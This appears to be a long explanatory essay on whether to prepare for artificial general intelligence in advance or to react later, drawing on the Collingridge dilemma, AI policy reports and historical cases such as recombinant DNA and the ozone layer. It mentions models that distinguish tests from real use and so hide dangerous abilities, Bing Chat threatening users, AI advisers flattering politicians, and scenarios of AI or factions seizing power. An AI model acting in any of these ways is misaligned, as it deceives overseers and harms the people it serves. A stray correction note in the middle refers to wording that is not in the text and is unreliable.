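# Preparing for artificial general intelligence before or after it arrives, and how public framing affects preparation

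## What it means to prepare before or after the event

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as writing software, planning research or arguing a legal case. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most such work. Several companies are trying to build both. If they succeed, the effects on employment, security and government could be very large. Governments, firms and voters have to decide how much to do in advance, based on forecasts, and how much to leave until they see what happens. People who work on technology policy have long debated this choice, and much of the thinking about AGI draws on that debate.

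### What counts as AGI

Researchers share a rough idea of AGI but disagree about the threshold, partly because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level mathematics questions yet have trouble counting the objects in an image. Someone who reads "most cognitive work" as an average over many tasks will call such a system general well before someone who requires competence at every task. People also disagree about whether the machine has to match a typical adult or a specialist in each field, and whether it has to do the work unsupervised.

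Even people who share a definition of AGI can disagree about whether a given system meets it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. A law that took effect "on the arrival of AGI" would therefore have no agreed starting date. Many of the effects people want to prepare for, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, also do not depend on any system meeting the definition.

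### Forecasts, reactions and general capacity

Anticipatory preparation means taking measures based on forecasts, theory or analogy, before anyone has observed an effect. A government prepares in this way if it pays to retrain office workers because economists expect AI to replace them. Reactive preparation means taking measures after an effect or incident has appeared, as the same government would if it waited to fund retraining until office workers started losing their jobs. Waiting lets officials see who is suffering and how badly, and makes it easier to persuade others that the problem exists. But it may leave them too little time to respond. If retraining takes three years to work and the jobs disappear in one, even well-designed help will come late. Acting on a forecast gives officials more time, but they may prepare for the wrong problem.

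Some preparation does not require an exact forecast. Bengio and colleagues expect that safeguards on AI will fail to prevent some incidents, so they discuss societal resilience, meaning the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better off whether a criminal gang, an AI agent or a flood disables them. Building this general capacity still takes some forecasting, because a finance ministry's choice between hospitals, power grids and laboratories depends on which shocks it thinks are likely, but that forecast can be much less precise than a date for AGI.

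### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

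The dilemma thus combines an information problem with a power problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now everybody can see these effects, but it is hard to change cars or how people use them.

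More diligent study in 1908 would not have solved the information problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the same dilemma, attributes the problem to how technologies develop. An early technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as firms deploy it at scale and it becomes part of social and economic life. The power problem has a similar cause. As Croy explains, technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. Collingridge saw further obstacles in competition between firms or nations, which narrows the options considered, and in experts who defend the technology their employers have backed.

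Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma through better prediction, as most attempts do. In his view, people who decide early face ignorance rather than risk, because they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised them to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only minor harm that they can undo soon and at little expense. He treated this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open, and he accepted that all of these usually cost more.

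According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A country that builds many small power stations can change its plans more easily than one that builds a few large ones, but it gives up economies of scale.

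He also described a trap in preparing based on forecasts, which he called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume high growth in demand, to be safe, and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right. A government that subsidised data centres because it expected rapid progress in AI could fall into the same trap, since the data centres would speed up that progress.

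Advanced AI shows most of Collingridge's warning signs. Bengio and colleagues report that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to all the services built on it. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, and cannot recall the model afterwards.

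Croy doubts that correctability can guide people who have given up on prediction. The cost of keeping a technology correctable depends on what monitoring and errors cost and how long errors take to fix, and nobody can estimate these early. If nobody in 1908 could foresee polluted air, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for detecting it. Even if mistakes are certain, they may not be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy concludes that some ability to predict is indispensable, that most technologies are predictable to some degree, and that developers who know little should pursue several paths and make sure that some of them are correctable.

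This is a good objection to any claim about how much to spend, but it is weaker when the order of the options is clear in advance. A company choosing between running a model on its own servers and publishing the weights knows which decision it could reverse, even if it doesn't know why it might want to. Genus and Stirling raise a difficulty that seems harder to answer, which is that Collingridge's small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems that need urgent, large-scale change. AGI would be such a problem if it came quickly.

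### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI policy version of the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technologies that become hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that bad policies can too.

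Rules based on computing power can become outdated. Some governments decide which models need closer control by how much computation went into training them. That made sense when they wrote the rules, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it works out an answer, and a threshold on training does not capture that gain.

Evidence is slow to arrive for both scientific and institutional reasons. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and some models now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice. Developers know what data they used and what problems they met, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons. Major laws take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month. If nobody has to report incidents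 or disclose test results, a government may wait for years and learn little. This is a strong argument for early measures designed to produce evidence, and Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce some.

The earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two other responses. Some schemes keep a safeguard ready but apply it only when new evidence of risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so a developer without that evidence has to delay the release rather than expose the public to a possible risk.

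### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance is an attempt to organise early action without claiming to know the future. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), David Guston defines it as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He divides the work into foresight, public engagement, and integration, which brings social and ethical questions into research. His main case is the National Nanotechnology Initiative, an American research programme.

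The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy countries, turned the idea into guidance for governments. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements:

1. Guiding values. Governments agree on the values a technology should serve and apply them from the setting of research agendas through to regulation.
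2. Strategic intelligence. Officials scan for weak signals, assess technologies and explore alternative futures.
3. Stakeholder engagement. They consult affected people early, and take care that vocal vested interests do not dominate.
4. Agile regulation. Regulators review rules in repeated cycles and try them out in "sandboxes", where firms test products under supervision. They may add non-binding standards and codes of conduct.
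5. International cooperation. Countries work towards shared analysis, agreed forms of evidence and common technical standards.

The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* gives the organisation's monitor of AI incidents and hazards as an example of strategic intelligence. Such monitoring reacts to things that have already happened, so anticipation and reaction overlap in practice. Strategic intelligence addresses Collingridge's information problem, and agile regulation lets governments correct their rules. Governments must still decide which measure to take first and how much to spend on it.

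### Framing

A government that wants to act early must also describe the problem to people who have not yet felt it. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave a widely used definition of framing in 1993. He described it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Two politicians can both have their facts right and still frame AGI differently. One might present it as a race against a rival country and call for speed, while the other presents it as an untested product and calls for licensing.

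Framing affects preparation because early measures need attention, consent and money before any harm is visible. After a disaster, much of the reason to act is visible in the damage. Before one, a minister can only describe something that has not happened, to voters who already know about hospital queues and rising prices. Voters may agree that AI is dangerous and still rank it below those concerns. Researchers call this ranking salience and distinguish it from opinion. Companies must also accept costs now to prevent a harm that they may never see. Even if a measure works, critics can say that the harm would not have happened anyway.

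### The position in late 2026

Governments have to respond to current AI systems while preparing for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, and capabilities are rising fast. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer systems have gone well beyond that. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades.

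---

In the last paragraph under "The Collingridge dilemma", the sentence containing the stray words "seems to me-free judgement" should read "Genus and Stirling raise a difficulty that is harder to answer: Collingridge's small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems that need urgent, large-scale change."

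## Deciding what to settle early and what to leave until later

No government can prepare for everything that AGI might bring, and delay weakens some measures much more than others. Suppose a ministry can take on only one of three projects: negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, setting up a register of large AI models, or starting a retraining fund. Collingridge would have advised it to choose the decision that is easiest to correct. That advice is sensible, but it gives little help when delay is itself a mistake that nobody can correct.

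### Four tests for acting early

Officials have to apply the test of irreversibility to both the harm and the measure. A government can compensate workers for a lost year's wages, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials have reason to act before an irreversible harm happens, but they also have reason to hold back from an irreversible measure, because they could not use what they learn to correct a mistake. If both are irreversible, the test does not settle whether to act early.

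Another test is to compare a measure's lead time with the warning time. Lead time runs from the decision to the point where the measure works, and warning time runs from the first accepted sign of an effect to the effect itself. If the lead time is longer, a government that waits for the sign will be late, as when retraining takes three years and the jobs disappear in one. Warning time starts only when the sign is accepted, because nobody begins work on a measure while ministers dispute a sign that specialists have noticed.

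A measure that takes little time may still need to be settled early if the opportunity to adopt it will disappear. For example, rival companies could take only a week to sign an agreement to share safety research, but they might be willing to sign only while they are equally advanced and refuse once one of them has pulled ahead.

The remaining test is how much we would learn by waiting. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers two useful examples. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. That number reflected imprecise measurements, and better measurements settled the matter. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the figure mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and another year of study will hardly change it. Waiting is most useful when the uncertainty comes from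 imprecise measurements, as it did with the asteroid, and someone is working to improve them.

### An illustrative comparison

A small calculation shows how these tests interact. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not describe any actual risk.

A harm has a probability *p* of 0.1 and would cause a loss *L* of 1,000. Early action costs 30 whether or not the harm comes, and avoids 60% of the loss. Late action costs 50, which the government pays only if the harm comes, and avoids 20% of the loss. The expected cost of each option is the amount paid now plus *p* times any further payment and loss if the harm comes.

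| Option | Paid now | Paid and lost if the harm comes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Act early | 30 | 400 | 70 |
| Wait; late action avoids 20% | 0 | 50 + 800 | 85 |
| Wait; late action avoids 50% | 0 | 50 + 500 | 55 |
| Spend 5 now, so that late action avoids 50% instead of 20% | 5 | 50 + 500 | 60 |

With the original numbers, acting early costs 70 and waiting costs 85, so acting early is better, although nine times out of ten the government will have spent its 30 on a harm that never came. If late action could avoid half the loss, waiting would cost 55 and would be the better choice, even though the harm would be just as likely and just as bad.

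To put it generally, let *a* be the share of the loss that early action avoids and *b* the share that late action avoids. Early action is cheaper when

cost of early action < *p* × [cost of late action + (*a* − *b*) × *L*].

When *p* is 10%, acting early and waiting break even if late action avoids 35% of the loss. If late action avoids 20%, acting early is better once *p* exceeds about 7%. If it avoids 50%, *p* has to exceed 20%. If it avoids more than 62%, waiting is better even when the harm is certain. Two ministers who agree on the probability of a disaster can therefore disagree about whether to act early, because one expects the emergency services to prevent more of the loss.

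The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. The government spends 5 now on something that makes late action work better, such as trained staff or legal powers it can use at short notice. This option's total of 60 is better than both original options. It remains better for any *p* between about 1.7% and 16.7%, so people whose estimates differ by nearly a factor of ten could support the same spending.

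If officials in this example could learn for certain whether the harm was coming, while early action was still possible, they would pay 30 and lose 400 only in the one case out of ten where it was. Their expected cost would be 43, compared with 60 in the last row, so a monitoring system that gave such a warning would be worth up to 17. A warning that came too late for early action would save nothing here.

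A real decision would also have to account for the damage that early action can do, which the calculation leaves out, and a government that fears ruin will weigh a huge loss more heavily than *p* × *L*.

### What could wait for AI-assisted decision-makers

An unusual reason to wait is that AGI might help solve the problems it causes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines how far people can rely on this. It describes a common view that everything depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On this view, if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take control and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can ask it to deal with everything else. The view therefore implies that alignment is the only thing to settle early.

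MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, mainly because they think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would take three months from launch to Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Their second thought experiment illustrates that people would not speed up along with their technology. It compares the experience to living through the whole century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

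They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, hiring more people to search by hand helps only until that AI arrives. They expect nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences to come late enough for superintelligent advisers to help with them, but would like a few people to become experts in these areas now.

Other problems would arise before AI could help solve them. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with help from powerful people. The group would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI might also damage public reasoning, for example through mass persuasion, before it is good enough to help manage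 the problem.

Some solutions depend on human processes that better AI might not speed up. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and officials need time to learn a subject. The leaders in office when superintelligence arrives will make the first decisions about it, and voters and company boards may choose those leaders several years earlier without knowing they will have that role.

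Early rules can also set precedents. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only before anyone knows which country will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to sign. For example, the United States and China could each promise now that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

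They add that work done today can change what help people get from AI and when they get it. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models, and reforming the rules on procurement and confidentiality takes time. Developers are also deciding now whether AI advisers will flatter politicians or challenge them, and that behaviour could carry over to far more capable systems.

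The argument about seizures of power seems to me the strongest of these because it depends least on the forecast. It would hold even if technology advanced much more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, as long as AI could replace enough of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a would-be dictator now needs.

The argument about sharing is weaker. A guaranteed fifth and a one-in-five chance of everything have the same expected size, so a state's preference between them depends on how much it dislikes risk. A state that believes it is well ahead will want more than a fifth. The agreement would also have to bind a winner that nobody could coerce. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard and suggest that AI could help, but then part of the solution would come after the event that the agreement was supposed to precede.

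Precedents can do harm as well as good, because a treaty that lasts sixty years also preserves its drafters' mistakes for that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly address this problem by suggesting norms that expire, or that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy.

They also argue that much preparation costs little if the explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance, which is no use to someone who waits until they see smoke to buy it. That is fair for training officials or for research on the legal status of AI systems. But they also want data centres and the key parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, which is very expensive. Some preparations also conflict. Merging rival AGI projects would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but, as they acknowledge, increase the danger that a few people end up with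 all the power.

### The case that there will be time to respond

Much of this urgency disappears if the effects of AI come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to take decades, as the effects of electricity did. They separate inventing new AI methods from the later steps of building products, deciding to use them, and spreading their use through society. A sudden improvement in methods does not remove the delays at the later steps.

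One cause of delay is that errors are hard to find before people rely on a system. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the developers had in effect tested it on patients whose diagnosis was in the data. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

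Those figures are now two years old, but Kapoor and Narayanan still held the view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). By then even the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted that American growth and unemployment looked much as they would under an ordinary new technology.

In the worked example's terms, slow diffusion makes late action more effective, because most of the loss still lies ahead when the first signs appear. Officials can then study who is losing work before they design a remedy. For employment, this is a good reason not to commit large sums based on a forecast.

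This reason is much weaker for misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan recognise. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital's computers does not have to redesign the hospital's workflow first. For such risks they rely on societal resilience, much of which governments have to build before an attack. They concede that the American federal government has been slow to do so, and has yet to act even on measures that both camps support. Late action may therefore stay at 20% because nobody has spent the 5.

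Critics have also questioned how far the historical comparison applies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually, though its author thinks the policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

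Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the worked example because it starts from a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Catastrophic AI risk has no record of similar events and no precise model, so estimates of it are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of each policy are uncertain too, and sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

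This is a sound objection to anyone who calculates an answer from a single value of *p* and announces it as policy, but I think it is a weaker objection to the comparison as a whole. A minister who refuses to estimate a probability still has to choose between acting and waiting, and the formula shows how large *p* would have to be to change that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a judgement about probability when they describe their slow scenario as the median outcome. A government that planned only for that outcome would be underprepared if AI advanced faster.

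Narayanan and Kapoor recommend robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions fail. Examples are transparency rules, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Other policies are not robust, because they would help under one view of AI and do harm under the other. Limiting powerful models to a few developers might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave many services dependent on one model. Publishing models openly would spread power but might make a superintelligence impossible to control. They cautiously favour openness for now, along with readiness to change course. The irreversibility test counts against this position, because a change of course would affect only future releases.

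Their 2026 essay lists three features of what they call extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of anticipated harm, it burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and it bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also say that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on release delay access only briefly. They acknowledge that short delays can still help defenders. A hospital, for example, could use a few months to repair its systems.

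### How much evidence to require

Almost everybody in this debate favours evidence, but they disagree about what a government may do before it has much. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They also proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much danger AI adds to existing dangers, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. In 2025 they and three others published the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites.

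Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply to the 2024 article that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers routinely advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because those records may be used against them in court. Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to state a prejudice outright, but subtler biases remain in the way it describes people. A regulator who acts only on existing evidence will tend to miss harms that companies hide or that researchers find hard to study.

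Casper and colleagues therefore divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering leading models, having outsiders assess the risks, and reporting serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place. Britain and the United States each had one, a government AI institute.

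They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had commercial affiliations that the 2024 article did not disclose, and they compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's. Readers should know about the affiliations, but the affiliations do not show that the proposed standard is wrong. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because nobody could tell when a milestone such as "a taxonomy of risk vectors" had been reached, and a government could wait for it indefinitely. A detailed database of AI risks already existed when the authors proposed that milestone.

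The two groups disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, and they too call for a registry and incident reporting, but they don't say what regulators should do about either. Narayanan was one of the seventeen, and he and Kapoor support "evidence-seeking policies". The register of AI models is the one option of the ministry's original three that nearly all these writers could accept.

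Casper and colleagues call the risk of requiring registration "practically negligible", since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for a register, but an outside assessment of every leading model costs more. They answer that the largest developers have already promised similar things, but a firm that has made no such promise would still face the added cost.

The bigger difficulty is that information alone does not prevent harm. If a company reports a dangerous ability in March and the harm comes in June, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law gains very little from the report. For harms that are both sudden and irreversible, governments would have to adopt substantive rules on little evidence or accept the risk, even with reporting requirements in place.

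### How far ahead it is useful to look

A government that acts on thin evidence needs some limit on speculation. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) proposes a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. He recommends asking conditional questions within this horizon instead of making predictions. For example, if AI agents could reliably carry out long tasks for their users in an economy dominated by a few large technology companies, Lazar expects that they would concentrate power further. Regulators can work on that problem now without knowing when, or whether, agents will become that reliable.

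He thinks anticipation is most useful when progress is rapid, deployment could follow discovery quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. The last condition is a useful addition to the four tests, because acting early achieves nothing if people can't influence the outcome.

Lazar responds to the argument from slow diffusion by pointing out that a software update can reach billions of people overnight. By 2010, Facebook could apply new research on predicting ad clicks to 700 million users within months. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that making a technology available doesn't mean people use it, since they still have to change how they work. Each point holds for some applications. Facebook's new system could affect users without their learning anything, whereas a hospital has to retrain its staff. Officials should therefore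 expect the least warning where AI can affect people who have done nothing to adopt it.

Lazar cites early research on discrimination by automated decision systems as a success. He credits researchers who demonstrated the problem and proposed remedies with keeping the damage smaller than many had feared. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that research.

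People disagree more about whether AI that transforms every part of society lies within the horizon. Lazar thinks it does, and sees a real chance that it will arrive within ten years. If it does, he thinks it will probably resemble current systems, come from the companies now in the lead, and enter a world with roughly today's institutions. People who doubt these assumptions should also doubt that detailed preparation is possible. Lazar suggests fairly modest work, such as asking companies that want to build superintelligence how the public would keep democratic control of it, and finding where law and political theory assume that no person can be copied.

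The horizon also helps to sort MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. The questions of who controls the first very capable systems, which officials may use them, and whether a faction could seize power all arise in a world much like the present one. Settling other star systems would fall to a very different society, about which nobody today can say much. Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to discuss the subject now, because the coming space negotiations may be the last good opportunity. Governments may therefore have to act before they know enough to settle the question well. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions is a temporary agreement to send no settlement missions beyond the Solar System. This seems sensible, because it would require almost no sacrifice while nobody can launch such a mission, and a later generation that knew more could lift it.

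## Learning from earlier technologies

Governments have often had to act on a new technology before they understood it, and some of those decisions are now old enough to judge. These cases show how long it takes for a warning to lead to a rule and what prompts people to act, though they cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

### Choosing the cases

The choice of historical cases can determine the conclusion. Someone who favours early action will pick the ozone layer, where scientists warned of a real danger and governments dealt with it, while a sceptic will pick the American swine flu campaign of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

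Choosing cases by the warning is fairer than choosing them by the outcome. A historian can start with warnings that qualified people took seriously at the time and trace what happened after each one, whether or not anyone acted and whether or not the danger was real. Some warnings will still be hard to find, because hardly anyone writes the history of a warning that people ignored and that came to nothing. A count taken from history books will therefore overstate how often warnings are right.

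The best-known collection is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume's editors asked each case's author the same questions, starting with when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. The cases are therefore comparable, but they aren't a fair sample. The agency acknowledges that most are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. It also concedes in the introduction to the 2001 volume that most of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone-destroying chemicals, had discovered the ozone hole. Such authors know their subject well, but they are unlikely to be the harshest critics of the warnings.

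The table covers five cases, with similar questions for each. A binding action here means one that carries a penalty for people who ignore it, such as losing a grant.

| Case | First credible warning | First binding action | What prompted the action | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971, a biologist's telephone call | 1976, conditions on American research grants | Scientists' own worries; nobody had come to harm | 5 years | The feared dangers proved very small, and officials relaxed the rules |
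| Ozone layer | 1974, a hypothesis about spray-can gases | 1978, national bans on aerosols; 1987, Montreal Protocol | The hypothesis; for the treaty, also the ozone hole | 4 years; 13 years | Production of the gases collapsed |
| Year 2000 computer problem | 1993, an article in the trade press | 1998, a presidential order to American agencies | A fixed deadline | 5 years | Few serious failures; people still dispute how much of the work was needed |
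| Pandemic planning | October 2019, a draft report on an exercise | March 2020, emergency orders | The spread of COVID-19 | 5 months | The weaknesses in the report reappeared in the pandemic |
| Nanotechnology | 1986, a book about self-copying machines | 2003, duties on American research agencies | Hopes for an industry and fear of a public backlash | 17 years | No distinctive disaster; the programme's effect is hard to measure |

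Some of these dates are debatable. The programmer Bob Bemer wrote about the year 2000 problem in the 1970s, and counting from then would lengthen the lag from five years to more than twenty. The pandemic row has the shortest lag but by far the worst result, because the binding action came after people had started dying. A lag therefore means little unless it is compared with the time available. The cases are also famous and mostly American, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

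### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about an experiment with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack feared that the tumour genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is constantly used in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he put that part of the work aside. Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, describes the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

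By 1973 other researchers had made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, and what had been a private worry became widespread. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

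About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end a pause in some recombinant DNA research. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks and shower on the way out. They would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they would not do a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Containment would be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved.

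The NIH turned this into guidelines in July 1976. For one class of experiment, it required bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. It could enforce the guidelines by withholding funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Politicians proposed laws, but none passed. Within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

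Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, gives the most useful assessment for this report because she asks separately whether the danger was real, whether the measures worked as intended, and whether they would have helped if the danger had been real. The danger was close to non-existent. The measures worked as planned, except that the weakened bacteria were hardier than expected. It is much less clear whether they would have prevented a disaster. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. Those precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month.

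She also doubts that the scientists would have stopped a whole field. They wanted to continue their experiments and keep legislators out, and many felt that nobody should constrain science. The organisers left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. The scientists agreed among themselves, but Fredrickson describes five years of angry hearings, town meetings and lawsuits after the conference.

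People still draw opposite lessons from this episode. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos lists rival accounts of it as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist exercise that shut out the public. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but bred distrust later. Even critics of the process can learn from the design of the rules. A funding agency and its advisory committee could loosen them as evidence came in, whereas Congress would have had to amend a statute. Collingridge wanted early measures to be easy to correct in this way, but few have been.

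### The ozone layer

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described a danger that, unlike the one feared from Berg's bacteria, was real. They argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Before anyone had measured any ozone loss, they warned at a press conference that losing even a tenth of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

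The industry rejected the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*, the American National Academy of Sciences confirmed it in 1976, and by 1978 Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States were banning CFC aerosols. Theory and laboratory chemistry had been enough to justify these substantive rules.

International action took much longer, as the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* recounts. European countries settled for voluntary limits on production in 1979, a United Nations group began drafting a treaty in 1981, and twenty nations signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention set up cooperation on research but required no cuts. Two months later, Farman and his colleagues published measurements showing that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987, governments agreed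 in Montreal to freeze CFC consumption and then halve it by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

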